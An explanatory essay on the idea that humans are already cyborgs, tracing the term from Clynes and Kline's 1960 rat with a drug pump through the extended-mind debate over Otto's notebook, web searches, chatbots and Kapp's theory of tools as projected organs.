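# Are Humans Already Cyborgs? Extended Minds and the Internet as a Sense Organ

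## What it means to call a person a cyborg

A cyborg is an organism combined with artificial parts that work with it as one system. The word blends "cybernetic" and "organism"; cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Two researchers at a New York psychiatric hospital coined it in 1960 to describe a hypothetical kind of astronaut. In the 1970s, a novel by Martin Caidin and the television series based on it, *The Six Million Dollar Man*, established the popular image of a cyborg as a man rebuilt with machinery that makes him stronger than anyone else. More recently, some philosophers and anthropologists have applied the word to nearly everybody, arguing that people who think with notebooks, phones and the internet are already part machine. Some writers add that the internet works as a new sense.

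Sensible people disagree about whether humans are already cyborgs, though mostly not about the facts. They accept that billions of people carry phones, that few have electronics under the skin, and that humans need clothes to survive a Norwegian winter. Someone who associates the word "cyborg" with implants will say no, while someone who thinks of phones will say yes. Explaining what they mean by the word settles part of the disagreement, but they may still dispute whether something outside the body can be part of a person's mind or only something the mind uses.

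The confusion shows up in the press, where outlets have given the title of first cyborg to different people. Jennifer Gersten listed the candidates in a Guernica profile of two artists with implants. They include Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist with an antenna fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds; Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who in 1998 had a transmitter put in his arm to control lamps and other devices; Johnny Ray, a Vietnam veteran who lost his speech to a stroke and relayed messages through an electrode in his brain; and a rat.

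### The rat with the pump

The rat appears in *Cyborgs and space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960), the article in the magazine *Astronautics* that introduced the word "cyborg". Manfred Clynes built physiological instruments and ran a simulation laboratory at Rockland State Hospital in Orangeburg, New York, where Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, directed research. Neither was a space engineer, though later accounts sometimes wrongly call them NASA scientists. Their article grew out of a paper called "Drugs, Space and Cybernetics", whose title put drugs first because most of what they proposed was pharmacology.

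Clynes and Kline begin their argument with a fish that wants to live on land. It could carry some water with it, which they thought was like people flying into space in a sealed cabin full of air, but such a bubble bursts too easily. A clever enough fish with a good laboratory would design an instrument that let it breathe air. Likewise, Clynes and Kline wanted to change astronauts' bodies to suit space rather than bring Earth's environment along. They suggested, for example, replacing the lungs with a fuel cell that would break down carbon dioxide and recirculate the oxygen, so that astronauts would not need to breathe.

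"Cyborgs and Space" defines a cyborg as an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". "Exogenously extended" means that some of the parts come from outside the organism. "Homeostatic" refers to the processes by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood pressure steady. "Unconsciously" is important because an astronaut who had to keep checking the equipment that kept him alive would be "a slave to the machine". The purpose of the cyborg was to have the added parts regulate themselves, as the heart and glands do, so that the person could think about other things.

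They explained how this might work with blood pressure. A sensor reads the astronaut's pressure, and a controller compares the reading with the value that suits the conditions. The difference determines how much of a drug goes into the blood to raise or lower the pressure, and then the sensor reads again. This is the kind of feedback loop the body already runs, with some artificial parts.

Their working example was more modest. The photograph shows a 220-gram rat with an osmotic pump under its skin, a capsule that releases a drug slowly and steadily. Such capsules could deliver as little as a hundredth of a millilitre a day for 200 days. One that went into rats of about this size was 7 centimetres long and weighed 15 grams, which for a 70-kilogram person would be like carrying nearly five kilograms under the skin. The caption calls the rat "One of the first Cyborgs", which is generous by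 the paper's own definition. The pump worked without the rat's attention, but it had no sensor and so could not regulate anything, and a closed-loop system was still only a proposal.

### Three senses of the word

Later writers kept the word but dropped most of the definition. Coyne, in *The “intellectual cyborg”*, describes a usage that now ranges from reading glasses to prosthetic limbs. Because people in the debate switch between three main senses of the word without saying so, it helps to name each one.

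In the *bodily* sense, a cyborg is a person with working artificial parts inside the body. Someone with a pacemaker is the clearest case, and the closest to what Clynes and Kline had in mind. A battery-powered generator sends pulses to the heart muscle through an electrode, which can also sense the heart's own activity, and the wearer need not think about it. Another case is someone with a cochlear implant, which, according to the US deafness institute, NIDCD, bypasses the damaged parts of the ear and stimulates the auditory nerve directly. With time, the brain learns to recognise the signals as sound. A strict reading of Clynes and Kline's 1960 definition would exclude cochlear implants, because they neither maintain homeostasis nor work unconsciously, but almost nobody reads the word that strictly now.

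People who fit the bodily sense don't always want the label. In *How Technology in Our Bodies Will Make Us 'More Than Human'* (Weintraub, 2015), Michael Chorost, a writer who went deaf in 2001 and hears through a cochlear implant, says he avoids "cyborg" because it brings up myths of superhuman powers. He can manage a phone call, but he is still a person with a hearing loss. He also takes his processors off to write because he likes to work deaf. Harbisson, by contrast, decided that "cyborg" was the only word that described him. His artistic partner Moon Ribas, who had a chip implanted that shakes her arm when there is an earthquake, holds that anyone who identifies as a cyborg is one. That may be a reasonable rule for what to call people, but it doesn't settle whether the antenna, or a phone, is part of the person who carries it, because the answer doesn't depend on what Chorost or Ribas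 prefers to be called.

In the *cognitive* sense, a cyborg is a person whose mental processes run partly through devices outside the body. An example is someone who keeps every appointment in a phone and none in their head, and who consults it as readily as other people consult their memory. Amber Case, who helped found a field she calls cyborg anthropology, treats phones as external prosthetics in her talk "We Are All Cyborgs Now", and points out that people pat an empty pocket and groan as if they had lost a limb. The philosopher Andy Clark also calls humans "natural-born cyborgs" in this sense. The underlying view, which philosophers call the *extended mind*, is that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's thinking or beliefs. This sense is far from the example of the rat, because Clynes and Kline wanted devices that would need no attention, and a phone needs a lot of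 it.

In the *dependence* sense, a cyborg is a creature that could not live or develop as it does without technology. The person in the Norwegian winter is an example. So is anyone educated through writing, since their abilities would have developed differently without it. Donna Haraway and some other writers on technology are often cited for the idea that we are all cyborgs now, though Haraway's purposes were political and went well beyond dependence. In this sense, humans are plainly cyborgs, and have been for as long as they have needed clothes and fire.

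These three senses don't divide up every case neatly. Reading glasses are outside the body and help the eye more than they help thought, so they don't fit either the bodily or the cognitive sense well. But the distinction is good enough to identify the most common mistake in this subject, which is to collect evidence that people are cyborgs in the dependence sense, where evidence is easy to find, and then conclude that they are cyborgs in the cognitive sense.

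### How many people have working implants

Very few people have cochlear implants, though nobody has an exact figure. The Acoustical Society of America's *Looking Beyond Speech Recognition to Evaluate Cochlear Implants* (2025) gives more than a million people worldwide, but that number probably confuses people with devices. *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant* (2022) also puts the number of users at a million, but many users have two implants. *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years* (D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that around 30 percent of devices are in people with an implant on each side. If so, a million devices means roughly 850,000 people. Either way, roughly one person in eight to ten thousand has a cochlear implant.

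Even among the people who stand to gain most, implants are rare. D’Haese and colleagues compared the number of implants with the number of people who have profound or complete hearing loss, and got 2.5 percent for the world in 2019 and no more than 20 percent in most rich countries. (The lead author works for an implant manufacturer, and so has an interest in the gap looking large. But the calculation treats every device as a separate recipient, which pushes the percentages up.)

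Pacemakers are more common, but the world total is less well documented. *Perceived Social Support Among Patients with Permanent Cardiac Pacemakers* (Stavrou, Leftheriotis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual figure of about 3 million people, which comes from a 2015 paper and looks too low. *Leadless Pacemakers*, a 2025 article, puts implantations at about a million people a year. With only 3 million living recipients, people would keep a pacemaker for about three years on average, but nearly half of the 120 patients interviewed in Athens for the 2026 study had had theirs for five years or more.

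Denmark's figures are more reliable, because it registers every device. *The Danish Pacemaker and ICD Register* (Frausing, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52,039 people in a population of about 6 million, or one Dane in 115, were living with a pacemaker or an implanted defibrillator (a device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm) in February 2024. Denmark is rich and fairly old, and treatment there is free, so the worldwide rate must be much lower. Even at Denmark's rate, about 70 million people worldwide would have an implanted heart device, which is under one percent of humanity.

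A looser definition that counted any artificial part inside the body would include the many people with artificial hips, stents or dental implants. Whether a hip "works" in the relevant way is debatable, since it bears weight but regulates nothing and carries no signal. But no reasonable definition of the bodily sense makes *everyone* a cyborg, so anyone who says we all are must mean one of the other two senses.

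### Being part of something and being needed by it

Philosophers distinguish between what *constitutes* a thing, meaning its parts, and what merely causes or supports it. The muscle and valves constitute the heart, while the air in the room only supports what the heart does, even though the heart would stop within minutes without oxygen.

A thing can also have a part it does not need. Surgeons sometimes remove or close off the left atrial appendage, a small pouch that is part of one of the heart's upper chambers, and the heart keeps beating. So whether a person could manage without something does not show whether it is a part of them.

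Pacemakers illustrate the same point. Some patients become pacemaker-dependent, meaning the heart can no longer set its own pace. According to Stark, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporary Pacing for Electric Cardiac Stimulation and Neuromodulatory Cardiovascular Therapy*, doctors have no standard test for this. They usually turn the device down to 30 or 40 beats a minute and watch whether the heart takes over, and estimates of how many patients are dependent range from 2.1 to 16 percent. Two patients could have the same model in the same place under the collarbone, with only one of them dependent on it. She would need the device far more than he does, but it would be odd to conclude that hers is part of her body and his is not part of his.

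Clynes and Kline had already drawn this distinction, though in different terms. They used "cyborg" for an astronaut whose own self-regulation worked through added parts, not for one who depended on a sealed cabin for every breath.

The dispute about minds involves the same distinction between depending on something and having it as a part. Defenders of the extended mind say that a notebook or phone can be part of someone's remembering. Their main rivals defend *embedded cognition*, the view that thinking happens inside the organism but depends heavily on things outside it. On this view, memory depends on a phone roughly as the heart depends on air. Both camps can agree on how much people rely on their phones, so examples of dependence won't settle the dispute. The argument has to be about what makes something part of a mind.

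### Functionalism

Much of that argument relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is the state it is because of what it does. On this view, a state is the belief that it's raining because seeing rain tends to produce it and because it tends to make a person who dislikes getting wet take an umbrella, whatever the state is made of. Doctors already use the word "pacemaker" this way. They call the sinoatrial node, a patch of tissue in the heart, the natural pacemaker, and they call a battery-powered titanium device a pacemaker too, because both set the heart's rhythm. Functionalists think "belief" and "memory" work the same way. If they're right, it is natural to ask why location should matter when material doesn't, and whether an entry in a phone could do the job of a memory. But a functionalist can say no, because the answer depends on how the job is described, and a detailed enough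 description of what human memory does might exclude every phone.

### The claims to test

There are three claims at issue, and accepting one does not commit anyone to the others.

The claim that we are already cyborgs is false of nearly everyone in the bodily sense, and true but unsurprising in the dependence sense. The version worth arguing about is the cognitive one, that ordinary people's minds are partly made up of devices outside their bodies.

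Another claim is that the internet is a sense organ. Being artificial doesn't rule this out, since a cochlear implant is artificial and its users hear with it. Harbisson's antenna is a harder case because it responds to infrared and ultraviolet, which no human eye can see. But both devices pick up something physical in their wearer's surroundings and pass it on continuously. Someone who looks up the weather in Lima is reading a report, and whether that is more like seeing the weather or asking a friend about it depends on what counts as a sense.

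The last is that the technological changes happening now, and those still to come, are the same kind of change that writing and the steam engine brought, though perhaps faster or larger. This is the *continuity view*. Its opponents see a *difference in kind*, a change that can't be described as more of what came before. People who think humans have always been cyborgs tend to find the continuity view attractive, because if tools were always part of us, the phone is only the latest of them. But the continuity view doesn't follow, because a creature that has always been part technology could still encounter a technology that changes it in a way the earlier ones did not.

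## The case that minds already extend into tools

Most of the case for the cognitive sense of "cyborg" goes back to one short article, *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). It argued that thinking, and even believing, can take place partly outside the body, though Clark and Chalmers were willing to accept that consciousness occurs only inside the head. A note in the article says they are listed in order of how strongly they believed its thesis. Andy Clark, listed first, has continued to defend it.

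They argued first that some thinking happens outside the head, and then that some beliefs are outside it too. Some philosophers accept extended thinking but deny extended belief, as Record and Miller point out in *Taking iPhone Seriously*.

### Turning a Tetris piece

In the video game Tetris, the player turns and shifts falling shapes to pack them into rows. Clark and Chalmers describe a person who has to judge whether such a shape would fit a gap. She could turn the shape in her mind, press a button that turns it on the screen, or, some time in the future, use a brain implant that turns it as fast as the computer does.

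Rotating the shape in the mind's eye is clearly thinking, and Clark and Chalmers take it as clear that using the implant would be too. But the implant and the button carry out the same kind of computation, and the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull. That difference can't justify excluding the button, because the dispute is about whether being inside the skull matters. So they conclude that pressing the button can also be thinking.

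Real Tetris players can turn a piece with a button or in their heads. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded players' keystrokes and estimated that turning a piece 90 degrees with the button took as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Turning it mentally took 800 to 1,200, which Clark and Chalmers round to 1,000. The mental estimate came from a pilot test in which three players pressed a key to show whether two pieces, displayed side by side, were the same shape or mirror images. The further apart the pieces were turned, the longer the players took. The sample was small, and 100 milliseconds is the fast end for the button. But players averaged about 250 milliseconds between keystrokes, so a typical button turn takes roughly 450 milliseconds including selection, little more than half as long as the fastest mental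 turn.

Speed alone doesn't show that players use the button to think. They might decide in their heads where a piece should go and press the button only to get it there. If so, they would turn a piece only as much as its destination required, an average of one and a half turns for a piece with four orientations. Kirsh and Maglio found that players turned every kind of piece more than necessary, and sometimes started before they could have decided where it should go. A piece comes onto the screen a row at a time and can take half a second to appear in full. By turning it while part of it was still hidden, players saw the rest 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner.

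Players also made these early turns mostly when doing so gave them information. Some pieces look alike at first but enter at different columns, so a player who knows the columns can identify them without turning them. Players turned those pieces no more often than unmistakable ones, and turned early mainly the pieces they couldn't identify by column. Yet when interviewed, none of the players reported noticing that the columns differed.

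Kirsh and Maglio call moves like these *epistemic actions*, meaning physical actions done mainly to make a mental task quicker, more reliable or less demanding on memory. Later researchers have questioned whether experts rely on them more than beginners do, but the philosophical argument depends only on people sometimes using them.

Someone who believes in embedded cognition can accept all of this. Kirsh and Maglio wrote about actions that make mental computation easier, which is compatible with the computation happening in the head and the button only helping it. Clark and Chalmers need a further premise to show that the button is part of the computation.

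### The parity principle

Philosophers now call that premise the parity principle. It holds that if part of the world does something during a task that we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking. Clark and Chalmers wrote, "Cognitive processes ain't (all) in the head!"

Under the principle, location doesn't matter, though this is easily misread as requiring outside processes to closely resemble what human brains do. Clark counters this misreading in *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, by imagining Martians born with the fast-turning machinery that the human in the example had to have implanted. Nobody would hesitate to call what they do mental rotation, however much it differs from ours. The Martians also help persuade readers who never accepted that the implant was part of thinking. Readers who see the implant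 as just a gadget inside a skull have no reason to count the button as part of thinking either, and Clark and Chalmers said little to persuade them. The best-known critics also set location aside and look for other differences between what brains do and what tools do.

*Coupling* makes the button part of the process. The player acts on the screen, which changes what she sees and so affects her next move. Clark and Chalmers add that she gets worse at the task without the screen, just as she would if she lost part of her brain. But needing the screen doesn't make it part of her thinking, just as the heart's need for oxygen doesn't make air part of the heart, so the argument has to rest on the two-way influence. Clark and Chalmers find the same influence in people who do long multiplication with pen and paper, and in Scrabble players who shuffle their tiles to find a word, which they call "part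 of thought".

An opponent might object that real thinking is only what a person can do anywhere, without props. Clark and Chalmers agree that this portable core is worth studying. But portability doesn't rule out external aids, since people can count on their fingers anywhere and an engineer can carry a slide rule. If portability matters because it makes a resource dependable, a dependable calculator should also count as part of a person's thinking.

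### Otto and his notebook

The Tetris case involves a brief mental process, but beliefs last, and a person isn't thinking about most of them at any given time. Clark and Chalmers therefore needed another example to show that beliefs could also be outside the head.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. It seems clear that she believed it was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook entry does for him what memory does for Inga.

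One objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about 53rd Street when he read it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and reports that it is still the most common response he gets. He replies by asking why nobody describes Inga that way. We say that she remembered the address, not that she believed her memory held it, consulted her memory, and then formed a belief. Otto's notebook has become *transparent* to him, meaning that he is so used to it that he reaches for it without thinking, as people do with familiar tools. So beliefs about the notebook add as little to explaining where Otto walks as beliefs about memory add to explaining where Inga walks.

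Clark and Chalmers then argue that the remaining differences between Otto and Inga don't matter. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto doesn't have the notebook in the shower, but Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. Inga probably has a faster connection to her memory than Otto has to his notebook, but a friend of hers with a slow connection would still believe what she could recall. Otto also has to look at a page to remember, while Inga doesn't. Clark and Chalmers reply that the robot in the *Terminator* films sees its memories displayed in its field of vision, and these are still memories.

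Clark and Chalmers finish by imagining a twin of Otto, identical to him from the skin inward, who once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake and so walks there. If beliefs explain where people walk, the two men believe different things, though nothing inside their heads differs. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, among others, had already argued that what a person's thoughts are *about* can depend on things outside her. In Putnam's example, two people who are alike inside have different thoughts because the stuff they call "water" is a different chemical on each of their planets, but they behave in the same way. Otto and his twin walk to different streets because of what is written in their notebooks, which is why Clark and Chalmers call their own view *active* externalism.

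Clark and Chalmers argue that we *ought* to use the word "belief" to cover the information in Otto's notebook, whether or not people already use it that way. They think this broader notion would group together things that work alike and explain more. Someone who insists that Otto just has a good notebook therefore isn't making a factual mistake, and would have to be persuaded that the broader notion is useful. It is useful for predicting where Otto will walk, but less useful to a doctor treating his Alzheimer's, who cares about the difference between his memory and his notebook, which the broader notion plays down.

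### What the notebook has to be like

Clark and Chalmers didn't mean that every notebook is part of its owner's mind. They name four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- Constant use: when the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- Easy access: he can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- Automatic trust: he accepts what he finds there as soon as he reads it.
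- Earlier endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers regard constant use, easy access and automatic trust as crucial to whether information stored outside the head counts as a belief. They are less sure that the person must have consciously endorsed the information earlier, because she can perhaps pick up a belief subliminally, or through someone's tampering with her memory. As a case loses these features, the word "belief" fits it less and less well, and in intermediate cases there may be no answer to whether the person has the belief.

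"The Extended Mind" (1998) allowed that some files on a person's own computer might count as part of the mind, but said the internet "is likely to fail on multiple counts" unless the user is unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Few people met that description in 1998, but a great many do now.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark uses a shorter list of criteria that omits earlier endorsement. By these criteria, Clark says, Otto's notebook qualifies but a book in his own home library does not. Neither does mobile access to Google, because people don't automatically trust what they find with it. Yet according to Record and Miller, Chalmers offers his iPhone as an example of an extended mind, and Clark lists iPhones, BlackBerrys and laptops as possible extenders. These judgments are compatible because a phone stores its owner's notes and also gives access to what strangers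 have written.

### Long multiplication and the cyborg brain

Otto's notebook replaces memory he has lost. Most tools aren't replacements, and they would be much less useful if they only did what brains already do. The central argument of Clark's (2000) essay *Natural Born Cyborgs?* is that tools typically complement the brain and don't need to copy it.

He pictures the brain as an organ for completing patterns. You hear the first bars of a song and recall the rest. An organ like this is good at recognising faces and catching things, and poor at long chains of exact steps, or as Clark puts it, "Good at Frisbee, Bad at Logic". People manage the long chains anyway, and he thinks that they do it largely by using things outside the head to break a hard problem into easy patterns. (He credits the idea to a group of researchers on artificial neural networks, including David Rumelhart and Geoffrey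 Hinton.)

Clark's example is 667 times 999. On paper you start with 9 times 7, which is 63, so you write 3 and carry 6. Then 9 times 6 is 54, and adding the carried 6 makes 60, so you write 0 and carry 6. The next digit is also 6, so you get 60 again, which completes the row as 6,003. The other two 9s produce the same row, shifted one and two places to the left, and adding the columns gives 666,333. You never need to do anything harder than recall a times table and add small numbers. The paper stores the partial results, and the columns keep each digit in its place. Clark concludes that the whole loop of brain, hand and page solved the problem, not the brain alone.

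*From computers to cultivation*, an article on evolutionary psychology, distinguishes the parity principle, where an outside resource is functionally equivalent to something the brain does, from a *complementarity principle*, where the resource does something different that adds to what the brain does. Showing that notebooks don't work like human memory is therefore no objection to complementarity. But complementarity doesn't by itself provide a test for when a useful thing has become part of its user, since a hammer also complements the hand.

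Clark also claims that human brains are built to take in tools. They are unusually plastic, so experience changes their structure, and people spend a long childhood learning in protected conditions. He cites Steve Quartz and Terry Sejnowski's view that experience during childhood helps build new brain circuits as well as adjusting existing ones. If that's right, a child who learns to write ends up with a brain that has developed around writing. This would explain why people take in tools so naturally, but it doesn't show that the tools are parts of them, since the brain also develops around things it merely uses. Clark says it is largely unresolved what small biological difference set humans on this path, and he calls the whole essay an impressionistic sketch.

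He has no implants and says he doesn't even wear glasses, yet he calls it the "plain and literal truth" that he and his readers are becoming cyborgs, and perhaps already are. On his account, the trait is as old as speech and has spread since through counting, writing and print, so phones did not make anyone a cyborg. In 2000, he expected the important development to be technology that adapts to its user while the user adapts to it. He thought such tools would be hard to tell apart from the person.

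### A contact list, a web search and a chatbot

Consider a woman who knows two phone numbers by heart and keeps the rest in her phone.

Her contact list is a good case of extended belief, though perhaps not quite as good as Otto's notebook. She never rings anyone without it, can find a number in seconds, doesn't wonder whether it's right, and entered most of the numbers herself. If Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, she believes that her sister's number is the one in the list even while the phone is in her bag. But Clark stipulates that Otto won't say he doesn't know something until he has checked his notebook. If you ask this woman for her sister's number, she may well say "I don't know it, let me look", and Clark and Chalmers treat a ready "I don't know" as a sign that the information is less clearly part of what someone believes.

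Now suppose she searches the web for Charles Darwin's date of birth. She may search often enough to meet the condition of constant use, and access is easy as long as she has a signal. How far she trusts the result depends on the question. She will probably accept a date of birth without question, but read several sites before believing anything about a lump in her neck. The search fails the condition of earlier endorsement, because she can't have endorsed a page she has never seen.

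That is the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure of. If they drop it, a person who searches readily and trustingly already believes nearly everything she could quickly find, including the birthdays of people she has never heard of. Clark doesn't want that result. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, recalls Clark's remark that he wouldn't know all the facts in the Encyclopaedia Britannica just because he had paid the instalments and found room for it in his garage. If they keep the condition, it rules out most of the web, with exceptions like the recipe she finds on the same page every Christmas.

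Then she asks a chatbot, a program that composes its replies with a statistical model of language. This is even easier than a search, since she gets one answer instead of a page of links. But chatbots sound just as fluent when they are wrong, so a careful user checks the answers that matter. The more she checks, the less the chatbot meets the trust condition, which oddly implies that gullible people's minds extend further than careful people's. She also can't have endorsed the answer earlier, because it did not exist until she asked. If she asks again tomorrow she may get a different one, and in the meantime there is no stored entry that could be her belief. Notes that a chatbot has saved about what she told it are more like Otto's.

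A chatbot is a better candidate for part of a user's thinking than for a store of her beliefs. If she drafts an argument, reads the reply and changes the draft, she is in the kind of loop that Clark and Chalmers found in Tetris. Their examples of extended thinking include people brainstorming round a table. They also allowed that one person's beliefs might depend on another's memory, and mentioned the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell, who rarely forgot them, recognised people for him at 36 national championships in a row. If Nell was part of his memory, a chatbot could be part of its user's mind in a similar way, though Nell had earned his trust over a long marriage.

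### The web-extended mind

Paul Smart states the claim about the web most carefully. He defines the *web-extended mind* as a thinking system whose parts include resources on the web. His hypothesis is that the web can, at least sometimes, help make up the physical machinery behind a person's mental states and processes. He then asks whether people's actual use of the web is enough to extend their minds, and finds that the conditions for an extended mind need work before we can use them to answer the question.

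Otto's notebook contains his information, but a phone often has to fetch it, so in a tunnel you can have your phone in your hand and no access to your notes. Smart concludes that the information must be available, but not on any particular device. A person can reach the same page from a laptop, a phone or a watch, so he doubts that the constant availability of any one object needs a separate condition when easy access already covers it.

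Smart thinks Clark's verdict on Google relies on a guess about people's behaviour. It might be wise to scrutinise what one reads online, but that doesn't mean people do, and Smart wants evidence. Psychologists have since run many experiments on memory and searching. The trust condition also can't forbid all checking, because the brain checks its own memories as it retrieves them. On Smart's reading of Clark, the condition excludes only a kind of scrutiny that we wouldn't apply to our own memories.

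Smart thinks ordinary web pages are weakest on access, because the fact you want is often buried in a long document. Another philosopher, Ludwig, replied that Darwin's date of birth is at the top of his Wikipedia article. Smart answered that it may move when someone edits the article, or when you read it on a smaller screen. He put more hope in programs that could pick out a single fact and deliver it. When he asked Siri, Apple's phone assistant, when Darwin was born, he heard the date, 12 February 1809, almost at once. Chatbots now do this for almost any question, so access is no longer much of an obstacle, and the case against counting the web as part of the mind depends mostly on trust and earlier endorsement.

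Smart also imagines a walk in a forest with a friend, who points to an unusual tree and asks whether you know what it is. You say yes and hold a leaf up to the camera in your headset. Software identifies the leaf, consults an online database, and shows you the name in your field of view. Smart asks why, if looking things up were as quick and reliable as remembering, we shouldn't say you knew the name before you lifted the leaf. The example is a good test of intuitions, partly because it mixes a question about ability with one about belief. It seems fair to say that with the headset on you *can identify* trees, since that describes what you're able to do. It is much harder to accept that you already *believed* this one was, say, a hornbeam, because you had never encountered the information in any form.

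Smart lists distance among the problems still to solve. If Otto kept his notes in an online database on the far side of the planet, it would be strange to think of part of his mind as being there, though a defender can reply that the parity principle sets no limit on distance.

Harry Halpin reaches a more confident conclusion in *The Co-Evolution of the Extended Mind and the Internet* (2022), using his own conditions. A technology must be portable, and it must be robust, which means that it works dependably and fast enough for the problem at hand. For example, owning a French dictionary counts as knowing French only if you can answer a French speaker without an awkward wait. The technology must also augment the person by adding an ability, improving one or replacing a missing one. Finally, it must be *dovetailed* with its user, which means that each has adapted to the other and the user trusts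 it automatically. Halpin finds that someone navigating with a smartphone map meets all of these conditions. He also says that the answer depends on the task, since a notebook is good enough for finding a museum but useless for escaping a sabre-toothed tiger.

The map qualifies because Halpin, like Clark in *Memento's Revenge*, doesn't require the user to have approved the information in the past. Drivers have never seen most of the roads their phones direct them to. Record and Miller consider nearly the same case, a driver navigating with a phone's GPS, and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that competent drivers often don't trust the directions automatically, and shouldn't, because they have a responsibility to check them. If so, the phone doesn't meet the trust condition when its owner uses it well. Both sides appeal to what ordinary users do, but whether users trust the directions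 automatically surely varies between a routine drive home and a night in the mountains.

### Generative AI

Generative AI raises the further question of whether an AI system could itself have an extended mind. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) explore this by building Digital Andy, which combines one of the language models behind ChatGPT with a database of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words in all. When someone types a question, a separate program converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and passes them to the model along with the question. The model therefore answers with the help of an outside store, as Otto does.

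The researchers asked the model the same 20 questions with and without the database. Without it, the model answered "Who is Otto?" by discussing the name's Germanic origins. With it, the model correctly described the man with the notebook. But when they switched the database off and told the model to impersonate Clark, it again described Otto correctly. Clark's work was evidently in its training data, which raises the question of whether an outside memory counts as part of a mind if the same information is already inside.

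To answer it, they imagine Inga using a notebook as Otto does, though she could have remembered the address. They see no reason to treat her differently from Otto, as long as the notebook is what guides her. A person who does a sum on paper is thinking with the paper even if she could have done it in her head. This matters beyond Digital Andy because most people with phones are in Inga's position, not Otto's. If tools extended the mind only by doing what the brain can't, healthy people's minds would extend much less than enthusiasts suppose.

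The comparison with Otto fails because Digital Andy's model doesn't initiate the search. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, whereas the model only receives what the other program has fetched. One could as easily say that the model is part of the program's extended system. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy doesn't qualify, though they note that this is the lead author's view and that the three of them don't all agree on how much the problem matters. They expect the problem to disappear for models that determine when to consult an outside source, and they noted that ChatGPT could already search the web without explicit instructions.

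The same test can be applied to human users, though Smart and colleagues set out to answer a different question. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and acts on the reply passes, because she starts the process and feels its effects. Software that offers to finish her sentences is a harder case, because she didn't ask for its suggestions. Smart and colleagues discuss a helper called George, who fetches information for Otto, and think Otto might still count as having an extended mind if George were responding to his requests or anticipating his needs. By that standard, software that follows what she is writing and suggests the next few words may also qualify.

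In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose the term "midtended" for the way generative AI can combine with human thinking. They place it between *intended* creation, which a person directs from within, and *extended* processes, which bring in things from outside the organism. A writer who keeps a sentence suggested by software seems to fit, because she approved the sentence but hadn't been going to write it. Otto only gets back what he wrote in his notebook, which is a reason to doubt that his case can settle what to say about hers.

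People might also be parts of a larger system, rather than the ones being extended. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that many people who use AI services are becoming nodes in a "global brain network", and she relates this claim to the extended mind in a series of lectures (Schneider 2024). If Smart and colleagues' test is a good one, whether a device is part of a person or a person is part of a larger system depends on who starts the process and who acts on the result. That's easy to tell when a woman looks up her sister's number, but harder when an app decides what to show her and records how she responds.

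## The view that humans are technological by nature

Anyone who uses Clark and Chalmers's argument has to apply it separately to each tool, asking whether a particular notebook or phone serves as memory for its owner. Another argument that humans are already cyborgs avoids this by starting from human nature. It holds that people have never lived without tools and never could have. If that's right, the claim applies to everyone who has ever lived, including those who died long before writing, and it needs no theory of where thinking happens. This is the dependence sense of "cyborg", but the philosophers who defend it mean more than needing certain tools to survive, such as a coat in a cold climate.

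### Kapp and the projected hand

Ernst Kapp was a German émigré who read Hegel in rural Texas in the mid-nineteenth century. His 1877 book is arguably the first philosophy of technology, according to Kirkwood and Weatherby's *Operations of Culture* (2018). In a passage translated in *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018), Kapp discusses a remark he attributes to a meeting of the Berlin Philosophical Society. The speaker said that wherever humans appear, they must first invent a way to live, so art and science do for them what instinct does for animals, and that in this way they create themselves, even their bodies.

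Kapp thought that people unconsciously model the things they make on their organs. *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (Brey, 2000) lists some of his examples. The bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of the hand a bowl, and the arm and hand a rake, an oar or a shovel. Kapp also compared telegraph cables to nerves and railways to blood vessels. People often notice the likeness only afterwards, and Kapp thought they learned about themselves by noticing it.

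Many tools don't clearly resemble any part of the body. Brey gives fishing nets, books, lighters and aeroplanes as examples, and adds that although you can compare a net to webbed fingers, anything resembles anything else in some respect. Gehlen (1957) had already observed in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* that the oldest and most decisive inventions had no model in nature. Nothing in the body or elsewhere in nature resembles a wheel turning on an axle, and Gehlen thought the idea so abstract that the old civilisations of South America built elaborate states without it.

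The media theorist Marshall McLuhan held a weaker version, that every tool does what some organ does, with more power or speed, whether or not the two have a similar shape. Brey replies that no part of a human being gives off even a modest amount of light, so an electric lamp can't be amplifying what an organ does. Explosives, electromagnets and roads are further exceptions.

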